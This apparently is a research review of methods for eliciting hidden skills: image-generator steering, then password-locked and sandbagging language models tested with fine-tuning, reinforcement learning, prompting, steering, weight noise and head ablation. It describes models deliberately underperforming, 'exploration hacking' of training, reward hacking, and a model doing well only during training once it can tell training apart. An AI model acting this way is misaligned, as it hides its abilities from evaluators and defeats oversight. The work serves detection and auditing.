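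With all 54 combinations equally common, prompting and steering the text embedding both succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the researchers removed every picture with a square in front from the training set, prompts could no longer produce one. Steering the text embedding still did so in more than half of the attempts, presumably by drawing on squares the network had seen at the back. In another training set, a shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Steering separated the colour from the shape moderately well, but prompting failed. In the simplest case, where only a single combination was missing, as in the circle experiment, prompting did best. The advantage of steering in a finished model therefore depends on the kind of gap in the training data.

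This search gives the model much more help than Park and colleagues did, since it uses pictures of the very thing the model is failing to produce. The vector added to the text embedding has 5,120 adjustable numbers, so the search might be teaching the network something new. One of the other experiments provides evidence against this. When the training captions described fewer than two of the four attributes (the colour and shape of each object), steering succeeded less than 30% of the time on average, despite the target pictures. If the search could supply any missing skill, it should have succeeded there too. Both prompting and steering also became much less reliable once a concept appeared in fewer than about 1% of the training pictures, although steering was less affected.

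The researchers also steered Stable Diffusion v1.5, a released model, with vectors fitted to 200 pictures of each target. The steered examples include a more accurate beaker, a person walking left instead of right, and a rainbow in shades of grey. Steering was less dependable in FLUX.1, a larger image generator studied in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025). A direction for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Applying a direction at every step also left visible flaws, so the FLUX.1 researchers steered only the first five of seven steps. If directions in large models work only with related prompts, a failed intervention is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

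Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, used an intervention that leaves the model's weights unchanged and does not require the tester to know what is missing. They noticed that a generator could draw a child riding a swing but not a carrot riding one. In the models they studied, every token of the prompt has its own vector, and these vectors pass through the same layers as the picture. Before each layer, Kang and colleagues stretch the vectors by a factor of 1.3 along the directions in which they differ most, so that "carrot" and "swing" remain more distinct. They also turn one of the remaining directions towards the overall meaning of the prompt, which they estimate by subtracting the embedding of an empty prompt.

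On RareBench, a set of unusual prompts, Stable Diffusion 3's score for rare properties rose from 49 to 90 out of 100 when GPT-4o judged the pictures, and from 33 to 85 when people did. The gain on relations between objects was smaller, from 51 to 61 as judged by GPT-4o. The complaint about best-of-sweep scoring only partly applies here, because Kang and colleagues used the same factor, 1.3, for every prompt and every model. But 1.3 also scored best on RareBench when they tried values from 1.0 to 1.5, so they tuned the method on their main test. A rival method in which a language model guides the generation scored 89 for rare properties, so changing the embeddings is not the only way to get these pictures.

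On GenEval, which tests more common requests, the method raised one FLUX version's score for the position of objects from 0.22 to 0.39 but lowered its colour score from 0.79 to 0.70. Stretching the vectors without the corrective turn was unreliable. In a test with 500 random seeds, it moved the embeddings closer to the prompt's meaning for about three quarters of the seeds. When it moved them away, the rare element often failed to appear.

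Kang and colleagues extended the test to CogVideoX, a family of video generators. With the larger of two versions, the score for relations between objects rose from 39 to 70, but the score in one category fell slightly. They write that most categories improved by more than 20 points, but their table shows a gain of that size in only 4 of the 32 comparisons. The results support the view that released models can generate more than a plain prompt brings out. Kang and colleagues could not test the claim about timing, because they had only finished models and could not check whether any skill had appeared suddenly.

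Testers can also find skills in a video model without access to its internals. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google DeepMind's Veo 3 an opening image and a written instruction, and scored the video it produced. One task was to complete a coloured pattern so that its two halves mirrored each other. The single-attempt success rate differed between the best and worst wordings by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and by 64 points for random patterns. Extra attempts helped too. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 found a legal path at least once for 78% of them, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

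In a survey of 62 tasks, Wiedemer and colleagues took at least one success in twelve attempts as a sign that Veo 3 has an ability, and a success rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. The first standard is generous, because a model with a 5% chance of producing an acceptable video by accident would do so at least once in twelve attempts 46% of the time. The service they used to access Veo 3 also has a language model that rewrites every prompt before the video model receives it, so a skill that seems to be the video model's may belong to the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for their Sudoku example. For the mazes, the symmetry task and a robot navigation task, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model, could not reliably find the solution from the image alone.

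## Language models with a locked skill: what fine-tuning recovers

A researcher who fails to get a skill out of a model usually can't tell whether the method failed or the model never had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to study such failures in language models but knew of only a few natural examples, so they made their own by training models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. A tester then leaves the password out, tries an elicitation method, and sees how close the model comes to that score. If the new score stays low, the method failed, because the model is known to have the skill.

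The idea comes from *Password-locked models*, an earlier post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The post gives two reasons for studying such models: to test how well evaluations work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

### Building the lock

To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues collect two answers to each training problem, a good one from a strong model and a poor one from a weak model. They then fine-tune a capable model on both:

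$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(p + x + p,\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $p$ is the password, and each pair is a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared both before and after the problem. Of the prompts paired with poor answers, 20% had no password and the rest had a wrong one, such as "Swordfish are the best fish" or the opening moves of a chess game. Without the wrong passwords, the model might have learned to answer well whenever the prompt contained any odd sentence.

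The weak model is a smaller network that Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned to imitate the strong one. Before this training, it often made no real attempt at the task. Afterward, its answers were usually wrong but looked like real attempts, and the locked model learned to write similar answers.

The experiments used four tasks. In the coding task, the model writes a program, and a checker compares its output with the correct output. MATH is a set of mathematics problems that call for written working. In the code critique task, the locked model has to explain a mistake that GPT-4 put into a correct program. Software scores the critique by how close its meaning is to GPT-4's own explanation of the mistake, with a cut-off chosen by labelling 50 critiques by hand. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to virology, which the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

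| Task | Problems | Model that gets the lock | Weak model | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's programs |
| MATH | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia 1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Correct answers |

The number after each model's name is its approximate number of weights, so 7B means about seven billion. These were small models even in 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems to train the weak model, lock the skill, unlock it and run the final test. In one set of MATH runs, the locked model solved about 3% of the test problems without the password and about 45% with it.

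### Unlocking with demonstrations

The simplest way to unlock the model is to fine-tune it on a few problems with good answers, leaving out the password. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On code and MATH, the score came close to the ceiling, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four.

Training on a single demonstration means repeating it 256, 512 or 1,024 times. The researchers report whichever number of repetitions scored best on the test problems, averaged over three runs. Using the test problems to choose that number inflates the result a little, but it could hardly account for a rise from 3% to 45%.

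Fine-tuning needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover performance on MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits, and a model can learn that the answer to one question is C without learning to answer others correctly.

Critiques improved quickly when the locked model was trained on the reference explanations, but they never reached the ceiling, however many demonstrations it saw. This is probably because the strong model, which set the ceiling, had first learned from the reference explanations and then improved on them through further training with rewards. When the strong model's own critiques served as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. The lock was therefore no harder to remove on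 this task, but the reference explanations did not show everything the model could do.

Poor demonstrations had a similar effect. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, perhaps because they could not copy all of its errors, but they often remained far below the ceiling, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not close the gap. In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic tested Claude 3's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score in that test, because the demonstrations may have held the newer model back.

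They also fine-tuned the locked model on the weak model's answers, which should change nothing if only training on good answers breaks the lock. But it raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks, which suggests that part of the lock is so fragile that almost any training disturbs it. The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was strongest when training ran four times as long as in the main experiments, so it explains little of the main result.

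Another version of the lock used language instead of a password. The researchers trained a model to answer MATH problems well in English, with formulas in the usual mathematical notation, and badly in Spanish, with formulas in plain characters. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to unlock it, although the locking data had contained no good answers in that form. The model could evidently apply its English problem-solving ability in Spanish, and the demonstrations only had to show that good answers were expected there too.

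### Does unlocking one subject unlock the others?

A tester may have good demonstrations for only some of the skills that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single area and tested them on the other areas. They divided MATH by subject (algebra, geometry and numbers) and, separately, by difficulty. They divided MMLU into science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both code and MATH to see whether demonstrations of one would unlock the other.

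On MATH, demonstrations from one area worked as well as demonstrations from all areas. Unlocking also spread between code and MATH. On MMLU it usually spread, but how far depended on the subject.

Fine-tuning on one subject improved answers in others even when each subject had its own password. For example, biology demonstrations improved a model's answers on law. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correctness in general is more prominent inside the network than correctness in biology, so training on correct biology answers strengthens correctness in general. However, these locks were less secure even before fine-tuning. When each difficulty level had its own password, the model solved about 31% of MATH problems without any password, presumably because it could not reliably tell the levels apart.

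The lock also spread across subjects. In another experiment, the researchers left one subject out of the locking data, but the model still answered questions on it badly. They had hoped that demonstrations from such a subject might unlock the model more easily, but they report in the main text that this "isn't very effective". According to the appendix, unlocking took about as many demonstrations as in an ordinary locked model. A tester therefore gains nothing by looking for a subject that the locking data missed.

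### Rewards without demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write a good answer, but it is still possible to check one. A tester can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The simplest method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried is called *expert iteration*:

1. The locked model writes one answer, without the password, to each of 640 problems.
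2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program keeps the 64 answers with the highest rewards and chooses at random between ties.
4. It fine-tunes the model on those 64 answers, then goes back to step 1 with the new model.

They ran this for 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers in all.

Suppose a locked model gets 10% of the problems right without the password. In the first round, about 64 of its 640 answers are correct, which is just enough to fill the training set. Training on them makes correct answers more common. If the success rate rises to 20%, the next round gives about 128 correct answers, more than enough to fill the set.

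Now suppose that the success rate is 0.01%. The chance of getting even one correct answer in a round is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{640} \approx 6\%$$

In the other 94% of rounds, every answer gets a reward of 0, so the program trains the model on 64 wrong answers picked at random. If the rate stayed the same, about three correct answers would turn up over 50 rounds, each probably in a batch with 63 wrong ones. The model might solve as many problems with the password as the one that started at 10%, but it would almost never show that skill during training. Rewards can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, a limit called the exploration problem.

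Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the weak model with better and worse ones, from Pythia 7B down to a version with 400 million weights. On code and critiques, expert iteration recovered most of the hidden performance as long as the weak model was good enough. They also trained locked models to output random tokens when the password was absent, and reinforcement learning could not recover the skill from those models. Reinforcement learning also did badly on MATH when the weak model was Pythia 1B, which they attribute to a failure to find good solutions.

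The success rate on MATH was 3%, higher than 0.01%, which gives about 19 correct answers in the first round. But the other 45 answers in the training set are wrong, and some of the 19 probably reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which goes unpenalized because the reward depends only on the final answer. The model may then learn to guess better rather than to reason as it does when given the password.

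Iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation) compares two answers to the same problem and trains the model to make the better one more likely. It also recovered most of the skill on code and critiques when the weak model was good enough. It faces the same obstacle as expert iteration, because when both answers are wrong there is no better one to reinforce. Partial credit sped up the training a little. For code, however, the partial credit came from GPT-3.5's rating of each program, and the model eventually got worse because the programs GPT-3.5 rated highest were not always correct.

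Fine-tuning the model first on a few mediocre answers from Pythia 7B helped more. Reinforcement learning then often reached a high score in fewer steps. The demonstrations only had to get the model to produce some correct answers, which the rewards could then reinforce.

A model that was underperforming on purpose could exploit the exploration problem. In a commentary on the paper, Roger and Greenblatt describe "exploration hacking", in which a model almost never produces a behaviour that it expects humans will be unable to demonstrate, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. They think humans could counter this by editing the model's answers or taking answers from other models, which makes it hard for a model to be sure which behaviours its testers will never find.

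### Is an added lock too easy to remove?

All these models learned their skill before they got the lock, and earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes that more fine-tuning undoes. To test whether this explained their results, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models with the lock in place from the start. These models had 18 million weights and had to apply simple functions to four digits. For example, given two functions and the digits 1 6 1 8, a model had to write the result of the first function, 0 9 0 7, and then the result of applying the second function to that, 0 0 7 9. In the poor answers, half of the 32 functions left the digits unchanged.

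Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same degree as models locked later. This difference was modest, and a fairly small number of demonstrations eventually unlocked every model. Among the models locked later, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. Fine-tuning on poor answers did not seem to weaken a lock that had been there from the start, although this finding is preliminary. It is unknown whether the two-to-fourfold difference holds for a network with billions of weights, since training one from scratch was too expensive for this study.

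Even when a model is locked from the start, the lock doesn't resemble what might lead a model to hide a skill in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model may contain little more than a simple rule: answer well if the password is there, and badly if it isn't. In practice, whether a model hides a skill could depend on the context in much more complicated ways.

They also think that the hidden skill is unusually prominent in these models. Half of the locking data is good answers to the same kind of problem that the tester will use, so a demonstration only has to revive something the model has practised. The Spanish experiment weakens this objection a little, but even there the model had practised good answers in English. A released model may never have practised the task and may have to assemble the skill from other things it learned. The researchers therefore consider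 the small number of demonstrations needed to be better evidence about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary failures of prompting.

Reinforcement learning may also have had an advantage because the weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, so its answers contained some trace of the right approach. If a model's skill were hidden in another way, its answers might contain no such trace.

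Roger and Greenblatt note that nothing in a locked model controls how the effects of training spread, and they think this may be why unlocking spread so well from one subject to another. A model trying to hide its skills might improve only on the problems in the training set. They suggest testing this with a team of adversaries who retrain the model between rounds of elicitation, provided it still does well on the examples it has just seen. They still expect about a hundred ideal demonstrations to close 95% of the gap on tasks as narrow as MATH, at least for models built like current ones, though this is a forecast.

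The experiments also provide little evidence about a developer that tries to deceive its auditors. Such a developer could probably interfere with the fine-tuning, or train the model so that fine-tuning damages it.

### Larger models and weaker teachers

The result for single demonstrations has since held up in models with ten times as many weights as those in the 2024 study. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, locked two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One, Cedar, imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on a broad range of tasks. Its locking data contained school mathematics, chat and web text but none of the test tasks. The other, Oak, did badly only on computer security challenges, in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. Oak's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the description of the tools.

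For each test, the researchers fine-tuned the locked model repeatedly on one successful answer from a Claude model. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password on every task where it had been underperforming. Oak gained 35 percentage points on the security challenges, although the password had raised its score by only 13. The lock alone cannot explain the extra 22 points. Training on the answer may have taught Oak something new, or brought out skill that the original Llama model also failed to show. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the researchers chose the point in training with the highest test score.

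Models with no lock sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Several learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could repeat the game in the demonstration. A large gain after fine-tuning therefore does not show that a model's earlier poor score was deliberate. But this doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to know how well the model can do.

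Unlocking spread from task to task in Cedar but hardly at all in Oak. Oak was locked only on security challenges, so a demonstration of some other task had no lock to break. In the 2024 experiments, where unlocking spread even between areas with different passwords, the demonstrations always came from a locked area. Taylor and colleagues also trained their models to stop refusing harmful requests. This had unlocked similar models in earlier work but did not help with any of theirs. Their results support fine-tuning on the task in question, which is hard for open-ended work such as research, where nobody may be able to write a good example answer. They also warn that both of their locked models were made from the same original model, and that a model that reasons about when to underperform may be harder to unlock.

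Fine-tuning has also failed on locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on two password-locked versions of Mistral. After all their weights were fine-tuned, the models averaged 28% and 18%, but with five worked examples in the prompt they reached 58% and 51%. The first model's results also varied widely across the five fine-tuning trials. Both models clearly had the skill and the fine-tuning had failed to recover it, so a tester who tried only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated them.

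Ryd and colleagues (2026) study the two weaknesses found in 2024, poor demonstrations and rewards with nothing to reinforce, in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained models to underperform on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to unlock them with a supervisor too weak to check the answers fully. According to the summary on the website of MATS, a research fellowship programme, reinforcement learning alone almost always led to "reward hacking", meaning that the model got higher rewards from the supervisor without doing better work. Demonstrations alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

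Using demonstrations first and rewards afterwards worked much better. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that this recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with an 8-billion-weight Llama model as the supervisor. The article's explanation matches the exploration problem: the demonstrations break the habit of answering wrongly, so the model starts to produce correct answers that the rewards can strengthen. The method requires that the model cannot tell training from ordinary use. When it could, it was able to do well during training and underperform again afterwards.

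## Prompts, steering, noise and ablation tested on models that underperform

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights and usually some good answers to train on. A tester without these can still change the prompt. A tester who has the weights can also alter the model's activations or add random noise to its weights. None of these methods trains the model on the task, so a higher score is less likely to reflect something the tester taught it.

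*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and steering with fine-tuning on models that showed a skill only when given a password. Some were ordinary password-locked models like those Greenblatt and colleagues built. Others were *circuit-broken*, meaning that without the password both their answers and their internal activations differ from those of the unlocked model.

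On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning where possible.

### Worked examples and prefilled answers

A *few-shot prompt* puts several solved examples before the question. With a *prefilled answer*, the tester writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "The correct answer is", and the model continues it. Ordinary chat windows don't let the tester write part of the reply, so prefilling needs an interface that does.

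Later tests on Hofstätter and colleagues' models show that scores can depend heavily on the choice of prompt. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. With an ordinary lock and a prefilled answer, the base model scored 57% and the instruction model 50%, about as high as with five worked examples, which had beaten fine-tuning. The circuit-broken base model scored 61% with a prefilled answer but only 27% with five examples. The circuit-broken instruction model scored 25% and 28%, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions. A tester who tried only worked examples would have concluded that neither circuit-broken model knew the subject.

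Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four models without a lock, which they instructed to underperform. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The last column gives scores with random noise added to the weights, a method explained below.

| Model | No elicitation | Prefilled answer | Five examples | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 16% | 33% |
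| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 68% | 73% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 42% | 51% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 20% | 41% |

Both kinds of prompt worked well on Qwen, but five examples lowered Mistral's score to well below chance. Perhaps the examples clarified the task, which made it easier for the model to follow the instruction to answer wrongly. No single prompt helped all four models much.

Code may be harder to elicit than multiple-choice answers because it is longer. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a prompt only has to overcome the lock for that one letter. A program contains many decisions, and one bad decision can spoil it. If a prompt gives the model an 80% chance of making each decision correctly, the model will get ten in a row right only 11% of the time. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the finding that prompting worked on the circuit-broken model's multiple-choice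 answers and not on its code.

### Steering a language model

To steer a language model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs. They usually compute the vector from two sets of prompts, one that produces the wanted behaviour and one that does not. They record the activations at one layer for both sets, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{wanted}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unwanted}}}{\left\|\bar{h}_{\text{wanted}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unwanted}}\right\|}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

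Here $h$ is the activation on a new question and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The division gives $v$ a length of 1. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a variant to steer towards a topic rather than a behaviour, which subtracts the average activation over a list of nouns from the activation for one noun.

Steering is unreliable even on models that have not been locked. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but on many individual questions they had the opposite of the intended effect. Each vector was an average of the differences between pairs of activations, and steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that when the differences point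 in many directions, their average is a poor guide to any one question, and applying it more strongly does not help. The lengths of the differences are not the main problem. According to the survey of earlier work in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), results also depend on the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and can get worse on new kinds of input.

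*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to recover Llama-3.3-70B's score on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, by steering the model's internal representation of being tested. This had almost no effect, and the researchers suspect that the model did not use this representation when it underperformed. Steering with features that a separate network had extracted from the activations recovered part of the score, but the researchers could not tell whether this changed the intended behaviour or only added targeted noise. A short addition to the prompt worked best.

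Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, had more success by changing how and where they edited the activations. They computed $v$ from the same 40 questions under two conditions, one in which the model answers as well as it can (the honest condition) and one in which the lock is active. Instead of adding a fixed amount of $v$, they set the activation's value along $v$ to the honest average, $t$:

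$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose the honest average is 3, and two questions give values of −2 and 1 under the lock. Adding 5 to both gives 3 and 6, so the second overshoots. Tan and colleagues' edit sets both to 3.

In Tan and colleagues' account, the choice of layer matters because early layers record along $v$ whether to underperform, and a later layer uses this value to determine the answer. An edit can work only if it comes after the last layer that writes the value, since later writes would restore the old one, and before the answer is determined.

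The tests used three models with seven or eight billion weights. A single edit recovered the skill in 28 of 33 runs with ordinary locks or instructions to underperform, and the median recovery was 96% of the gap between the locked and honest scores. At that rate, a model that scores 10% when locked and 90% when honest would score about 87% after the edit. On circuit-broken models, the edit failed at every layer because many layers change the whole activation at once, leaving no single direction to correct.

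Another of their methods did unlock the circuit-broken models. The researchers ran the model once on the password, saved the vectors its attention layers stored for those tokens, and inserted them into later runs without the password. The exact wording of the password mattered surprisingly little, but the researchers already knew the passwords of the models they tested. The tests used only multiple-choice science questions, so they don't show whether the method works for code.

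These results suggest why steering could work in the small image generator and fail in Hofstätter and colleagues' tests. Park and colleagues wanted the same change in every picture, a bluer circle, and knew which direction represented it. The right answers to a test don't share a property like this, since one may be B and the next D. A steering vector can only change something the questions have in common, such as whether the model answers as well as it can. The network must represent this along a consistent direction, and the edit must reach it before the answer is settled. Park and colleagues made their edit early enough, before the drawing layers. Also, nobody had trained their network to behave differently when a password was missing.

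### Random noise on the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to a model's weights and tested it again. This noise should lower the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can. But an underperforming model has both a skill and something that suppresses it. If the noise disrupts the suppression first, the score rises, then falls as heavier noise damages the skill too.

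Tice and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated the sweep with five sets of random numbers and reported the *improvement ratio*:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

The ratio ranged from 1.18 to more than 10 for underperforming models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the others. A simple classifier using only this ratio told the two groups apart 96% of the time, including on models left out of its training.

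A high ratio doesn't mean the model has recovered all of its skill. A rise from 2% to 10% gives a ratio of 5, which is what a locked mathematics model achieved. On multiple-choice questions, noise could raise a score without recovering any skill. A model that deliberately avoids the right answers might score 10%, and if noise made it choose letters at random, it would score 25%, a ratio of 2.5.

Guessing can't explain all of the gains, though. Several tests asked for the numerical answer to a mathematics problem, which a model will rarely guess correctly. Tice and colleagues also told Llama-3-8B to get at most a given percentage of multiple-choice questions right. Noise improved its performance by more than 10% for every target below 70%, including targets well above chance.

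Their most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights. The prompt asked the model to do its best on school mathematics problems, but a note from the developer said they would not deploy a model that did too well. Its score on 30 problems fell to 66.6%. Two of the noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. A model with a two-in-three chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, so choosing the best of a few hundred copies hardly explains the result. But deleting just one phrase about monitoring from the prompt also restored full performance, so noise was not the only way to elicit the skill.

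Noise did worse when Taylor and colleagues tried it on their locked models, Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant but not consistent from task to task. Models that they had instructed to underperform, without training them to, typically had a ratio of about 2. A lock trained into the weights may therefore be harder to break with noise than an instruction, although Tice and colleagues had good results on two locked models.

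Niyigaba and colleagues chose the noise level using 400 questions separate from the test, so that they would not select a noisy copy that did well on the test by luck. With this noise, both locked versions of Mistral scored only 16%, and both circuit-broken versions scored about 0%. The noise presumably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that noise helps only if it disrupts the suppression more than the skill, and that harder tasks may depend on more fragile skills.

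### Switching off chosen attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues tried to disrupt the suppression more precisely. A language model's layers contain many *attention heads*, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their method switches off the heads whose activity, when the model underperforms, diverges most from the activity it normally correlates with.

They run the model on 400 questions under an honest prompt and again under one that gives it a reason to answer wrongly. For each run, they record every head's output at the last token of the prompt and measure how closely each pair of heads varies together from question to question. They link the 25% of pairs with the strongest relationship. A standard algorithm, applied to the honest condition, sorts the heads into groups whose members tend to vary together. For head $i$, let $k_i$ be the number of links to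 its own group, divided by the number of other heads in the model. The score is the change in this share:

$$\Delta_i = k_i^{\text{underperforming}} - k_i^{\text{honest}}$$

The heads with the most negative scores have lost the most links. The software chooses heads from every group in proportion to the group's size and sets their outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt. The rest of the network runs as before. Researchers call this *ablation*.

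In Mistral-24B, one of the four models tested, the average share fell from 7.0% when the model was honest to 5.9% when it underperformed. Niyigaba and colleagues repeated the comparison with four grouping algorithms on each model, and the share fell in all 16 cases, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points, so a change of wording alone does not explain the drop.

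Switching off the chosen heads raised the underperforming models' scores in all 16 cases by more than the average for each type of control. The controls switched off the same number of heads, chosen at random from the whole network, from the same layers, or from heads with similar numbers of links. The honest score never fell by more than 1.25 points. The 16 cases are not fully independent, because they come from only four models and the grouping algorithms often produce similar groups.

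Ablating (switching off) selected heads raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from 24% to 53% and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%, while ablating random heads barely changed either score. In a separate test on all 13,228 MMLU questions, Mistral gained only 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured the relationship between heads. Combining ablation with a prefilled answer brought Mistral to 37%, better than the prefilled answer alone but much worse than ablation alone. So combining methods does not always help, although Hofstätter and colleagues found that it tended to.

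The method needs an honest condition for comparison. If the tester told the model to underperform, the tester can create this condition by removing the instruction. For a locked model, it would require the password, which an auditor does not have. Niyigaba and colleagues therefore used the same model with a prefilled answer as a stand-in. This works only if the prefilled answer already recovers some of the skill. Otherwise, the model would underperform in both conditions, and the differences between them might have nothing to do with the lock.

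Under this restriction, the two ordinary locked versions of Mistral scored 58% and 51%, about the same as with five examples in the prompt. The circuit-broken versions scored 61% and 37% with ablation. The 37% is a real improvement, since prompts had left that model near chance. The method worked less well on a mathematics model that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, which reached only 11%. Such a model had reached about 45% with its password, although the two sets of questions may differ.

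Niyigaba and colleagues also trained a small number of new weights at the chosen heads instead of switching them off. This brought the ordinary locked models to about 52% each, far above what full fine-tuning had achieved. The circuit-broken models reached 57% and 39%, compared with 58% and 29% after full fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues claim that the lost links help to find heads worth changing, but they do not claim to have proved that the lost links cause the underperformance.

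### Gains in models that were not underperforming

An auditor may also want to know whether a model is underperforming at all. Taylor and colleagues tested this in an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. One team prepared five models: two locked models, Cedar and Oak, and three that were not underperforming. Another team had to work out which ones were underperforming.

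Prompting misled the auditors, who tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Cedar, a locked model, gained less from these prompts than a small unlocked Llama model did. One prompt raised the score of Oak, which was also locked, by 8 points on security challenges, but many prompts raised the unlocked models' scores by at least as much. The auditors also read the models' answers and examined their activations. Even so, before they could train the models, they identified only Oak correctly, wrongly suspecting all three unlocked models and clearing Cedar.

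Fine-tuning on a single demonstration, which unlocked both Cedar and Oak, was a better guide, but it also raised a small unlocked model's score by 10 points on one set of reasoning questions. When allowed to fine-tune, the auditors identified Cedar and cleared one unlocked model, but they still suspected the other two and now missed Oak. They ran out of time during the exercise to try fine-tuning on Oak's security challenges. Later analysis suggests that fine-tuning would have cleared one of the two suspected unlocked models if the auditors had had time to try it. Three unlocked models and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method raises a false alarm.

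In the table below, paired percentages are for the base and instruction versions of Mistral, as measured by Niyigaba and colleagues.

| Method | Access needed | Multiple-choice questions | Code, mathematics and tool use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Ordinary prompts | Locked: 58%, 51%. Circuit-broken: 27%, 28% | Prompting failed on circuit-broken code | Can lower the score, and often raises unlocked models' scores |
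| Prefilled answer | Control of the reply's opening words | Locked: 57%, 50%. Circuit-broken: 61%, 25% | Prompting failed on circuit-broken code | Effect varies greatly between models |
| Adding a steering vector | Activations | Failed on locked and circuit-broken models | Failed on circuit-broken code | Needs a consistent direction and the right layer |
| Setting one direction at one layer | Activations and an honest condition | Median recovery of 96% for ordinary locks and instructions; failed on circuit-broken models | Not tested | Fails if the lock changes the whole activation |
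| Noise on the weights | Permission to change weights | Locked: 16%, 16%. Circuit-broken: 0%, 0% | Mistral Large, with a reason to fail: 67% to 100% on 30 problems | Can destroy the skill along with the lock |
| Switching off chosen heads | Activations and an honest condition | Locked: 58%, 51%. Circuit-broken: 61%, 37% | 11% on a locked mathematics model | Depends on a good honest condition |
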